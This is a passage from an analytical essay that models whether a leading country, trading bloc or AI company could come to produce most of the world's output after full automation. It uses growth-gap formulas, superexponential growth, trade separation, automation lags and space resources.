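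China accounts for almost 30% of world investment and about 20% of world output at PPP, so its investment rate is about one and a half times the world average. If China still invested a larger share of its output than the United States once both economies were equally automated, it could grow faster. This would lend some support to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about authoritarian governments that reinvest more. But present saving rates may be a poor guide, because they were set in an economy where factories still need workers. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. That competition would bring investment shares closer together and shrink the difference in growth.

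### The rest of the world speeds up

The calculations so far use a constant growth rate for the rest of the world. Its actual rate is the average of its countries' growth rates, weighted by their output. The fastest-growing country's share of output rises over time, so the average rises even if no country's own rate changes. This effect is negligible over a few years of ordinary growth, but it becomes large once a second country has automated.

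Suppose the United States starts with 25% of world output, China with 17% and all other countries with 58%. The United States grows at 18 log points a year from the first day and everyone else at 3. After three years China automates too, and its growth rises to 18. The table sets initial world output to 100.

| Year | United States | China | All others | Growth of the rest of the world (log points) | US share |
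|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 17 | 58 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 43 | 19 | 63 | 6.4 | 34% |
| 6 | 74 | 32 | 69 | 7.7 | 42% |
| 9 | 126 | 55 | 76 | 9.3 | 49% |
| 15 | 372 | 161 | 91 | 12.6 | 60% |
| 20 | 915 | 397 | 106 | 14.8 | 65% |

The United States passes half of world output after 9.4 years. If China had never automated, it would have done so after 7.3. The delay is only two years because China's economy is still small when it automates and takes time to raise the rest of the world's growth. A forecaster who assumed that the rest of the world would keep growing at its year-3 rate of 6.4 log points a year would predict 8.6 years, which is too early.

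China's automation matters more at the higher thresholds. After twenty years, the American share would be 87% without it but is 65% with it. With China automating, the American share can never pass 70%, because the American economy stays 2.3 times as large as China's while the other economies' shares fall almost to zero. If the rest of the world, including China, grew at 3%, the United States would pass 90% in year 22.

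The result is also sensitive to investment rates. Suppose China reinvests 64% of its output after automating, while the United States reinvests 56%. China then grows at 22 log points a year. The United States now takes 12.2 years to reach half, its share peaks at just under 52%, and it loses its majority after about 21 years. It holds a bare majority for about nine years instead of gaining lasting predominance.

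A forecaster should separately project the output of the leader, the country most likely to automate second, and everyone else, then add the last two together each year to get the rest of the world's output. The formula with a single growth gap is still adequate if the leader's output passes that total before any other country automates.

### The case against high growth rates

Many economists doubt that a large economy could grow at close to 18% a year, most often because they expect that machines won't be able to do some tasks. If production needs every task, those tasks limit total output. Sytsma cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argued in 2019 that AI could sharply increase innovation but that such bottlenecks might still cap growth, for example if some stages of research still need people. He also cites William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2021 that runaway growth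 was not imminent but remained possible in the longer term.

Binder replies that workers released from the automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still have to handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. A country needs far less growth than that to outgrow the rest of the world. If it starts with 25% of world output, it reaches half after growing about 3.7-fold at Korinek and Suh's rate, or a little over threefold at Binder's fastest. By Binder's reasoning, a shortage of workers would stop it before then only if people still had to do more than about a quarter of the work.

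That reasoning assumes that the released workers can do the remaining tasks. A former accountant can't quickly become a surgeon or a reactor engineer, so if those tasks need rare skills, growth reaches its limit much sooner. Sytsma concedes that his model, in which agents replace people perfectly, may overstate growth for a similar reason. In studies, current AI works better as a complement to people than as a substitute for them. If that remained true of more advanced systems, his economy with tools, which grows at 2.0%, would be the better guide. The high estimates therefore depend on nearly complete automation, and the argument about bottlenecks is largely about whether to expect it.

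Fixed resources are a weaker objection over the period that matters here. If inputs that can't grow, such as land, receive 5% of the economy's income, output grows 0.95 times as fast as capital. By the time output has quadrupled, output per unit of capital has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.46. At Korinek and Suh's investment share, output growth starts at about 17 log points a year instead of 18 and falls to about 15 by that point. A country starting with 25% of world output would reach half after about 8.3 years instead of 7.3. Binder adds that mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect on overall growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and gas would last much longer.

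Binder's point about minerals concerns the world's supply, and a single leader may not have every material at home, though he thinks many countries have enough for an enormous industrial base. Electricity may be the tighter limit in the early years. Sytsma notes that his simulations put no explicit limit on energy, and that some runs contain thousands of times more agents than people. He cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. Binder's model of the build-out includes the time needed to expand the electricity supply, which is another reason to give more weight to his estimate of a slow start than to his estimate of the final doubling time.

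Slow adoption and regulation could also hold growth down. Binder thinks companies would adopt AGI more the way they hire skilled workers than the way they adopted cars or trains, and that a few years of delay would not stop the expansion. He also argues that if one state or country banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring one. Each year of delay would by itself mean that the leader outgrows the rest of the world a year later. If regulation held back only the leader, it could also change which country leads.

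The remaining objection is that people will want some services from other people. Binder accepts that babysitting and singing may stay human and become expensive compared with goods. He answers that this doesn't stop the production of machines, which is true but applies only to his physical measure. Real GDP grows at roughly the average rate of its parts, weighted by spending. Suppose half of output is reinvested and doubles every 20 months, while people spend the other half on human services that don't grow. GDP then grows at 21 log points a year instead of 42. Starting from 25% of world GDP, the country would reach half in 6.2 years instead of 2.8.

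## When growth speeds up with size

In most of the estimates so far, a large automated economy and a small one grow at the same rate if they invest the same share of output. Tom Davidson drops that assumption in his Superexponential Growth Argument, the main subject of his Forethought essay. He argues that after AGI a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, so a lead would widen even if the leader saved no more than its rivals and had the same laws and machines.

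### From output to faster growth

In Davidson's argument, a country today can use its output to buy more machines but not a larger population of workers. Once robots and AI can do all the work, extra output can pay for extra labour. That labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour.

This loop alone does not make growth speed up. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of full automation. In the simplest model, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. If A stays the same, the growth rate is constant and doesn't depend on the economy's size, as in Binder's yearly doubling.

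Growth speeds up if A rises, since each machine then builds more machines. But if A rises at the same pace everywhere, large and small economies speed up together and their shares don't change. A larger economy grows faster only if its size makes its technology improve faster, perhaps because it can run more automated researchers or because it learns more from producing more. Davidson's conclusion depends on this premise, and Trammell and Korinek give a reason to doubt the premise. If research consists largely of experiments that have to be done in sequence, extra researchers eventually stop helping. Technology then has a maximum rate of improvement, even in a large country.

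They also work out how strong the link through research has to be. Growth keeps speeding up if

ξ / (1 − α) > β

where α measures how strongly production responds to capital, ξ how strongly research responds to it, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In this model α equals capital's share of income, about a third today. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that, if machines do all the research, β is about three times ξ. Capital's share would then have to exceed two thirds. A later estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu lowers the requirement to 40%. So automating research alone would fall short on either estimate, but automating production as well would be enough. If machines did all the work and natural resources took 5% of income, capital's share would be 95%.

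The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these models are very sensitive to α near 1. If α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. This is correct if technology is fixed, but if research also responds to output, growth can keep speeding up even when α is well below 1.

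### The equation and its end date

Davidson draws his graphs with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Under the equation, one divided by output starts at 1/Y0 and falls by k every year. It reaches zero after 1/(k Y0) years, when output becomes infinite. For an economy that starts out growing at 3% a year, this takes 33 years. Its output doubles in the first 16.7 years, again in the next 8.3 and again in the next 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33 years.

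No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation can describe only part of the path. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) lists infinite output among the objections to such models. A similar curve fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and extending it gives infinite output by 2047. Kremer (1993) used the same equation for population since prehistory and noted that it would give an infinite population if richer families had not begun to have fewer children.

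Physical limits leave room for much growth first. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, which allows about twelve doublings of energy use. The time needed to build things would probably slow growth sooner, although Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, machines and factories could double in weeks. The equation is most useful well before its end date, and any result that appears only in the last few months deserves little trust.

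### Separate economies

Suppose the world consists of one economy of size 25, one of 20 and eleven of 5, adding up to 100. They don't trade or copy one another's technology. If k is set so that the largest grows at 3% a year, then at the start the economy of 20 grows at 2.4% and the small ones at 0.6%.

| Year | Portion of the time to the leader's end date | Leader | Economy of 20 | Eleven economies of 5, together | Leader's growth (log points a year) | Leader's share |
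|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 | 20 | 55 | 3 | 25% |
| 16.7 | 50% | 50 | 33 | 61 | 6 | 35% |
| 26.4 | 79% | 120 | 55 | 65 | 14 | 50% |
| 30.0 | 90% | 250 | 71 | 67 | 30 | 64% |
| 33.0 | 99% | 2,500 | 96 | 69 | 300 | 94% |

The leader passes all the others combined about 79% of the way to its own end date. A larger k would make every date earlier but leave the 79% unchanged. If the growth gap had stayed at its initial 1.9 log points a year, the leader would have taken 57 years to pass the others, instead of 26.

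The leader reaches higher shares of world output much sooner than it would with a constant gap in growth rates. It reaches 90% after 32.8 years, only about six years after passing half, but by then its economy has to be doubling every five months. It passes half while growing at 14 log points a year, less than Korinek and Suh's 18, so reaching a majority doesn't depend on extreme growth rates.

The result depends on how strongly growth responds to size, which nobody has measured for an automated economy. Suppose that doubling an economy raised its growth rate by 41% instead of 100%. Starting from the same 3%, the leader would pass the others after 45 years, when its output had grown nearly tenfold, compared with less than fivefold in the table.

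### Why trade makes a majority necessary

Countries do trade, and Davidson treats economies that trade extensively as one economy whose growth depends on their combined size. If the other twelve countries in the example trade with one another but not with the leader, they form an economy of 75, which initially grows at 9% a year while the leader still grows at 3%. After five and a half years, their output has doubled to 150 and the leader's has reached 30, so the leader's share has dropped from 25% to 17%. After ten years, it is below 5%.

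If the leader trades with the other countries, the whole world grows at 12%, and everyone's share of output stays the same as long as the gains are proportional to size. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain for more than a proportional gain. Without a deal, it would trade with nobody and its share would shrink towards zero, so it has little leverage. He adds that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

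With only two economies, the one that starts larger grows faster from the first day, and the one that starts smaller falls behind. The condition for outgrowing a united rest of the world is therefore a majority at the start, held by one country or by a trading bloc. A short formula gives the speed. One divided by output falls by k each year on both sides, so the difference between the two sides' figures never changes. It follows that

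output ratio = 1 + m × (starting output ratio − 1)

where m is the number of times the leader's output has grown. A starting ratio above 1 makes the bracket positive and the ratio climbs, while a ratio below 1 makes it negative and the ratio falls.

A bare majority gives the leader little advantage for a long time. The last column of the table uses the same k and stops when the leader's output is doubling every year, as in Binder's estimate.

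| Leader's starting share | Starting output ratio | Growth in its own output before it reaches 90% | Its share when its output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 196-fold | 59% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 36-fold | 77% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 16-fold | 85% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 6-fold | 92% |

A bloc with 51% of world output would have to be doubling its output every three weeks before its share passed 90%. Davidson's essay requires only a doubling every couple of years, but it assumes that the leader keeps up that pace for as many years as it is ahead.

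The majority condition has two exceptions. If the rest of the world broke into separate economies, a leader with less than half could still outgrow the rest, as it did when nobody traded. The condition also assumes that everyone gets the new technology at the same time. If the leader automated first, its k would be higher for a while. A country with a 25% share would outpace a united rest of the world as long as its k was more than three times theirs.

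An early lead in automation could also raise a country's share of world output to half, after which its size would keep it ahead. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States, partly because Britain's share once rose eightfold, and for China if superintelligence needs a massive industrial build-out. To reach half, a country starting at 25% would still need the same 110 log points of extra growth as before.

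A bloc might skip that stage. The United States and its treaty allies meet the condition with their 56.3% of world output at market exchange rates, but not with their 39.0% at PPP. The PPP share seems more relevant because the equation concerns the growth of real production. Even starting from 56.3%, the bloc's output would have to grow about 28-fold to reach 90% of the world total. Its members would also have to trade and share technology with one another freely enough to grow as one economy.

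### What cutting trade would cost

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's example is computer chips, which are made in many steps across different countries. If the United States stopped trading, it could not produce more chips until it had rediscovered what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, knows.

He suggests that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would not change their shares of world output. If the leader produced 60 units out of 100, its output would fall to 20 and everyone else's would fall from 40 to 13.3, so the leader would still have 60% of the total.

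An equal fall is a special case, however. If the leader starts with 60% of output, and its output is divided by a while everyone else's is divided by b, it keeps its majority only if 60/a is greater than 40/b, so a must be less than 1.5 times b. If the others' output halves, the leader's must stay above a third of its old level. For any starting share, a/b must be less than the starting ratio of the leader's output to the others', so a bloc with 51% would lose its majority if its output fell by about 4% relative to the others'.

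Which side would lose more if the two stopped trading with each other is uncertain. *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects* (Ramondo, Rodríguez-Clare and Saborío-Rodríguez, 2013) finds that small countries gain more from trade than large ones, so they should lose more without it. This favours a large leader over any single small country. But the excluded countries would still trade with one another, and together they might be nearly as large as the leader. A side that lost access to one machine or material it could not replace might suffer far more than its size suggests.

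Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss because fast growth would soon make up for it. How soon depends on when the break happens. In his equation, growth depends on current output, so a threefold fall in output also cuts the growth rate to a third. A bloc with 60% that was growing at 7.2% a year before the break would then need 28 years to regain its old output. If the factories survived and growth kept its old rate, it would still need 15 years. For an economy that had been doubling every year, the two figures are 2.9 and 1.6 years. The loss would amount to the "few weeks of slower growth" that he mentions only if output had been doubling every week.

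He considers gradual separation especially plausible. The leader would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, and its output would keep rising, though more slowly than with full trade. A threefold loss is 110 log points. Spread over ten years, it reduces growth by 11 log points a year, so an economy growing by 12 log points a year could still grow slightly. An economy that doubled every year could separate in under two years without shrinking.

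A leader with a majority could therefore wait until growth was fast before starting to separate. In the model, shares stay constant while everyone trades, so the leader loses nothing by waiting. In practice, the main disadvantage of waiting would be that its trading partners would use the time to copy its technology.

Alternatively, the leader could threaten to cut off trade. Since it would pull ahead even without trade, it could demand terms that let it do so while sparing everyone the loss of output. Davidson notes that this works if each side acts as a single unit. Private firms in the leading country would sell their technology for their own profit, without charging for what the buyer's country learned from it, so the government would have to block many of those sales.

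### Whether a majority could split again

The members of a successful bloc might have to fear that some of them will form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then by the same argument 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. If this continued, two people would be left after seven rounds. Anyone who joined the first majority without knowing who would be in the later blocs would have about a 4% chance of being one of those two. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever broke away.

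The fear would be realistic for American allies. In Davidson's rough figures, the United States has 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%, a total of 50.5%. Once this bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States and Japan would have 57% of its output and could outgrow the other members. The United States would then have 86% of what the two produced and could do the same to Japan. European governments that foresaw this would have a reason not to join.

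Davidson gives four reasons why the objection might fail. The members might take the risk anyway, just as people stage coups even though one coup makes later ones more likely. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and expect that no smaller group would later unite around anything as motivating. AI might help them make binding promises never to split. Or the majority might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing.

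Government power is the stronger of the two, since states already prevent secession. It would be less reliable if a few owners controlled most of the machines, because the government might depend on them for revenue and weapons. Ideology is a weaker guarantee for an alliance, because the American and Japanese governments could both remain democratic while leaving other democracies behind.

### Has growth risen with size?

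The best evidence that size matters comes from societies that had no contact with one another. Kremer compared five regions that rising seas separated after the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the ability to make fire, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

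Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's equation also predicts only about a sixth of the population density that he reports for the Americas. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* gives a second test. At early European contact, Pacific islands with smaller populations had simpler technology. Two earlier tests on continental populations had found no such pattern, but they lacked data on how much contact those populations had with others.

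The effect largely disappears among modern countries. In *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, Rose compared 200 countries over forty years and found that small ones trade more but show no other systematic difference, in income or anything else he examined. According to Ramondo and colleagues, a standard model in which larger populations produce more ideas puts Denmark's income per head at 40% of the American level, while the actual figure is 94%.

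These comparisons mostly concern income levels, but growth rates give little more evidence that size speeds up growth. According to Davidson's 2021 report, income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, although those economies became many times larger. In *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) found that growth rises with the amount of research a country does in 26 emerging economies, but not in 19 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When they left out China and India, the estimated effect of research staff in emerging economies fell by about two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although they still report some significant effect of scale.

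Two explanations would reconcile this record with the Superexponential Growth Argument. One is that modern countries trade and learn from one another, so their growth depends on the size of the world economy rather than the size of their own. The other, which Davidson favoured in 2021, is that higher output stopped leading to more people, and therefore to more researchers, in about 1880. Automation would restore the link by turning output into AI researchers. If either explanation is right, the modern data do not refute the argument, because large countries would not be growing faster today even if it were sound.

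The little evidence that growth speeds up with size comes from isolated societies whose populations grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year. For that evidence to apply, a modern bloc would have to recreate much of that isolation while building robots. A forecaster should therefore start with a constant growth gap and treat faster growth from size as a separate assumption that needs its own justification. If the assumption is false, producing most of the world's output does not in itself help a bloc increase its share. A bloc with 60% of world output that stopped trading would still have 60% afterwards if both sides lost the same proportion of their output, and it would be poorer.

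## How long the lead lasts

The growth gap from automation closes once the followers have automated too. If they get the same boost to growth as the leader some years later, the length of the delay limits how far ahead the leader can get. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives that limit. The paper, a technical note for a calculator from Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer, estimates what poor countries would lose by automating late.

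### Why a fixed lag opens a growing gap

In Latham-Proença's model, employers give a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply than people. The cost of machine work falls by a steady percentage each year, so machines take over one task after another. In a poor country machines cost more to finance and run, while labour is cheaper, so each task passes to machines later. The delay is

lag = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

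where the cost disadvantage compares the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the two countries. If the ratio is ten times higher in the poor country and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years. The lag is the same for every task, so the follower automates along the same path as the leader, ten years behind.

Write D for the lag and b(t) for the extra growth that automation gives the leader in year t. Followers get b(t − D) in the same year, so automation adds b(t) − b(t − D) to the growth gap. When these yearly gaps are added up, most of the terms cancel, because followers have by now received everything the leader received more than D years ago. What remains is the leader's boost over the last D years. Once the boost has been at its full size B for D years, the total is B × D and stops rising. The output ratio has then grown by a factor of

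e^(B × D)

In Latham-Proença's central case, annual growth rises from 2% to Korinek and Suh's 18%, so B, the increase in the growth rate, is 16 log points. If the followers lag by ten years, the leader's output grows by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95, relative to theirs. The leader's growth rate takes 15 years to rise, and the followers' rate finishes rising ten years later, so the relative gap widens for 25 years.

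The gap in output widens even though the lag stays the same, because each year of lag represents more growth. A follower ten years behind on the same path produces what the leader produced ten years ago. Since then, the leader's output has risen by 22% if growth is 2% a year, but to six times its earlier level if growth is 18%. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is therefore larger in the second case by the same factor of 4.95.

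### The lag a leader needs

A leader passes half of the world total only if its growth boost times the rest of the world's lag (B × D) exceeds ln(M), where M is the rest of the world's starting size divided by the leader's. With a boost of 16 log points a year, a country that starts with 25% of the world total needs a lag of at least 6.9 years, and one that starts with 20% needs 8.7. The table shows the leader's share when the gap stops widening.

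| Starting share | Lag needed to reach half | Final share, 1-year lag | Final share, 5-year lag | Final share, 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.8 years | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| 20% | 8.7 years | 23% | 36% | 55% |
| 25% | 6.9 years | 28% | 43% | 62% |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 33% | 49% | 68% |

The lags in the second column are also the times the leader would take to pass half of world output with a constant growth gap of 16 log points a year. If the whole boost arrives on the first day, the leader has to pass half before the followers start. If the boost builds up gradually, the leader reaches the same final share, but later. On Latham-Proença's 15-year path, with a ten-year lag, a country that starts at 25% of world output has 32% after ten years and passes half in year 16. With a seven-year lag, it takes almost 20 years to pass half.

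The less automation raises growth, the longer an automated economy's lead must last for it to outgrow the rest of the world. Latham-Proença calculates that growth would level off at 7.7% if machines took over only half of the tasks that people do now, and at 12.1% if they took over three quarters.

| Case | Boost (log points a year) | Lag needed from 25% | Lag needed from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks automated | 5.7 | 19.3 years | 24.3 years |
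| Three quarters automated | 10.1 | 10.9 years | 13.7 years |
| All automated, 18% growth | 16 | 6.9 years | 8.7 years |
| All automated, 30% growth | 28 | 3.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Yearly doubling, rest of the world at 3% | 66 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Faster automation doesn't necessarily help the leader. In Latham-Proença's model, the falling cost of machines determines how quickly the leader automates and how soon the followers do. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the ten-year lag would shrink to five, and a country starting at 25% would end with 43% instead of 62%. A forecast that combines very fast automation with a long lag therefore needs a reason why followers would be held back once machines are cheap.

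The ten-year figure also describes the wrong followers for this purpose, because Latham-Proença applies it to low- and middle-income countries and counts China among the leaders. At market exchange rates, the countries that are neither advanced economies nor China produce only about a third of the output outside the United States. Suppose China automated one year after the United States, the other advanced economies three years after, and everyone else ten years after. With a boost of 16 log points, the American share would rise from 25.5% to 39%. Using the output-weighted average lag of 4.9 years in the formula would overstate the share at 43%, because the followers with the shortest lags end up with most of the followers' output. Even if the third group never automated, the American share would not pass 43%, so the lag of the closest large rivals matters most.

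Ordinary growth cancels out of the formula because Latham-Proença compares two possible paths for the same economy. Between real countries, any difference in ordinary growth adds up alongside the boost. Measured at PPP and at this year's growth rates, the United States would lose about 9 log points in ten years, far less than the 160 it would gain from a ten-year lag.

The followers might also never get the full boost, for example because they lack electricity or skilled managers. Suppose the leader's annual growth rises by 16 percentage points at once and the followers' rises by 14 points five years later. A leader that starts with 25% of world output has 43% when the followers' boost begins. It then keeps growing two points faster than they do and passes half in year 20. The test assumes that followers eventually grow as fast as the leader, so even a small permanent shortfall can overturn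 a negative result.

### Head starts that feed on themselves

In Sytsma's 2026 RAND study of decisive economic advantage, the gap between leader and follower can keep widening after the head start ends. The two differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Using AI more widely can improve it, and the extra income can pay for more hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantages fade and these feedbacks take over.

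The two economies converge in about a fifth of 4,000 runs, however long the head start, and the gap tends to keep growing in the others. A longer head start mostly makes the result more extreme. When investment responds quickly, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one. A country that starts with a quarter of world output would end up with 97% if its output grew a hundredfold relative to the rest of the world's.

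These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. For each run, Sytsma draws a rate at which the gap in AI quality grows or shrinks on its own, with all values between −0.30 and 0.50 equally likely. In five eighths of the runs the rate is positive, so the gap feeds its own growth from the start. Those runs produce 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The study does show that a head start of a few months could matter for decades if better AI makes AI improve faster. Without that feedback, hundredfold gaps are rare, and the fixed-lag formula is the more natural starting point.

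### Leads counted in doublings

When growth is very fast, a lead is easier to measure in doublings, by dividing the lag by the doubling time. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Two doublings would take a country from 20% of world production to 50% if the rest of the world did not grow. If the rest grows at 3% a year, the country reaches 48.5%, and a country that starts at 25% reaches 56%.

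A two-year head start would raise China's share of world manufacturing value added from 28% to 59% and the United States' share from 17% to 44%. The United States would need a lead of almost two and a half years to reach a majority.

A government that judges this kind of lead by shares of output could badly underestimate it for years. Suppose the first doubling takes four years, as it might in Binder's build-out, and later ones take one year each. The followers start two years after the leader and go through the same stages. A leader that begins with 25% of industrial output has 31% after two years and still has 31% after four, because both sides are in their slow first doubling between those years. The leader's output then starts to double every year while the followers are still in their first doubling, and by year six the leader has 56%.

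Davidson imagines two countries on the same accelerating growth path, one of which starts with 50% more output. At 3% growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country and more than 99% of their combined output.

The factor of 128 requires output to double every two years for all 14 years. On Davidson's curve, growth is at that rate only briefly. When the leader's output is doubling every two years, a 14-year lead would mean producing about six times as much as the other country, or 85% of the combined total. The example also assumes that a larger economy grows faster. Otherwise, both countries would speed up on the same date, and having 50% more output would not put one 14 years ahead.

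A lead in output can also be expressed as years of technological advantage. According to the summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode with Davidson and William MacAskill, double a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure fits ordinary growth, since an economy growing at 2.3% a year doubles in 30 years. But the conversion only works if the extra output comes from better technology. At 30 years per doubling, the United States, with 15 times Russia's output, would be more than a century ahead. Binder's doublings need no new technology, and a country two doublings ahead would have four times as many factories as its rival, possibly of the same kind.

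### Whether one company could do it

The same count applies to the single AI company in Davidson's Forethought essay. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging other projects. Even $1 trillion a year would pay for only a quarter of a percent of the world's machines, so the company could not buy a majority of them. It would have to own machines that build more machines, and build enough of them before a competitor's AI caught up.

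If $1 trillion of machines doubled every month for nine months, the company would have $512 trillion of them, against about $400 trillion everywhere else. Davidson got the $400 trillion by assuming a world output of $100 trillion and four dollars of capital for every dollar of output. World output is now $128 trillion, so the same method gives $512 trillion, and the company would only match the rest of the world. These calculations also value every machine at its original price, which would probably collapse if the number of machines doubled every month.

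Davidson first counted the nine months from AGI. He reasoned that if the rest of the world got equally good AI while it still had more machines than the company, it would build more machines in its next doubling and learn more from building them. It would soon have better technology too, and the company would never catch up. He then moved the start to the end of the burst of software progress because a competitor could match the company's AI only after that burst ended. By then the company would also have had more time to experiment with robots.

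He also thought he had undervalued experience gained in sequence. The company would go through many doublings, and could use what it learned from each generation of machines to build the next. The rest of the world might build as many machines in a single doubling but learn less from them.

However, Davidson's preferred version of the scenario starts the company with less: a six-month lead and about $250 billion of machines, which double monthly at first and then faster. Six monthly doublings would bring the machines' value to $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else has. To pass everyone else's $400 trillion in six months, the machines would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still thinks the company would probably fall short, though with less confidence than before.

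The company's suppliers are another obstacle. Davidson expects the company would move faster by working with firms such as ASML than by reinventing their machines. But ASML could refuse to sell cheaply, wait six months and deal with the next company that gets equally good AI. If suppliers like this took a large part of the gains, the number of machines might double on schedule without the company owning most of them. Davidson's scenario also requires governments not to intervene while one firm acquires more industrial capacity than any state.

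### What ends a lead besides copying

A leader's growth could slow because it has run out of improvements to make. Latham-Proença's formula covers this case too. If the boost eventually fades to zero, so does the leader's total boost over the last D years, and the gap closes.

Suppose the leader's annual growth rises by 16 log points at once, stays there for twenty years and then returns to normal. The followers go through the same twenty years with a ten-year lag. A leader that starts with 25% of world output passes half after 6.9 years and holds 62% from year 10 to year 20. Its boost then ends while the followers still have ten fast years left, so it loses its majority in year 23 and is back at 25% in year 30. The followers regain their share by completing the same path, without overtaking the leader's technology or copying anything faster than before.

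If the fast growth lasted less time than the lag, the length of the fast growth would set the limit instead. A shortage of energy is unlikely to end the growth that early. Sunlight on earth allows energy use to double about twelve times, which would take about 12 years at one doubling a year. That is much longer than the two-year lead in Binder's example.

Latham-Proença also considers a future in which followers outgrow the leader once the gap stops widening. This would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy without using them up. But machines take time to ship, and their owners charge for them. If growth depends mostly on owning machines, the gap is more likely to remain at e^(B × D) as long as fast growth continues.

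Rivals might also try to slow the leader down. RAND simulated tight controls on advanced chips and restrictions on the supply chains for new hardware, which the follower's side imposes once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version of these measures prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs in which a gap in AI quality does not feed its own growth, though there are only about 80 such runs. When the gap in AI quality does feed its own growth, the measures prevent a hundredfold gap in 12% of runs. A rival that expected self-improving AI to drive the gap would have to act earlier.

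### Making a temporary lead permanent

It matters less that the lead fades if the leader uses its best years to take something other countries cannot later reproduce. Davidson lists the high seas and patents among the candidates, but the largest is energy from the sun. Less than a billionth of it reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, or about thirty doublings, if it did not run out of raw materials. That is far more growth than the earth allows.

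In Forethought's essay, this argument works even if countries claim space in proportion to their economies. A leader with 90% of world output when the claims are made would get 90% of the solar system's resources. When its technology later reached its limits and the other countries caught up, they would have equally good machines but only a tenth of the energy and materials. A leader with 56% could keep its majority in the same way, but only if it reached space before its share fell. In the example where growth fades after twenty years, the leader has a majority for only about 16 years.

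Davidson is unsure whether a country could claim a larger share of the solar system than its share of world output. If a leader with 60% of world output could claim over 99% of the solar system, it would gain near-total economic dominance. Arriving first might give it enough of an advantage to do this. It might also persuade other countries not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on earth. But countries that foresaw the result would have strong reasons to insist on a share or to try to stop the leader.

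Readers of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same problem. One thought that whoever first began a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun, would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage, probably within 10 to 35 years. Another could not tell whether settling the solar system itself gives the first mover an advantage, or whether the essay's leader pulls ahead only because larger economies grow faster. If the second explanation is right, the space argument depends on a premise with weak evidence, and a leader could expect to keep the share it arrives with but not to enlarge it.

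## Subtracting growth that spills over to followers

Followers can gain from the leader's growth long before they automate. They sell it chips and ore, receive investment from its firms and copy its designs. A model with a fixed lag leaves out these gains, because followers gain nothing in it until their own boost begins. There are four common ways to include them, and which one is used can determine whether the leader ever reaches half of world output. The examples below again use a jump in growth from 2% to 18% a year, continuously compounded.

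### A fixed fraction of the leader's extra growth

The simplest assumption is that followers gain a fixed fraction, φ, of whatever automation adds to the leader's growth. If the leader gains B log points a year, the followers gain φ × B, and the formula becomes

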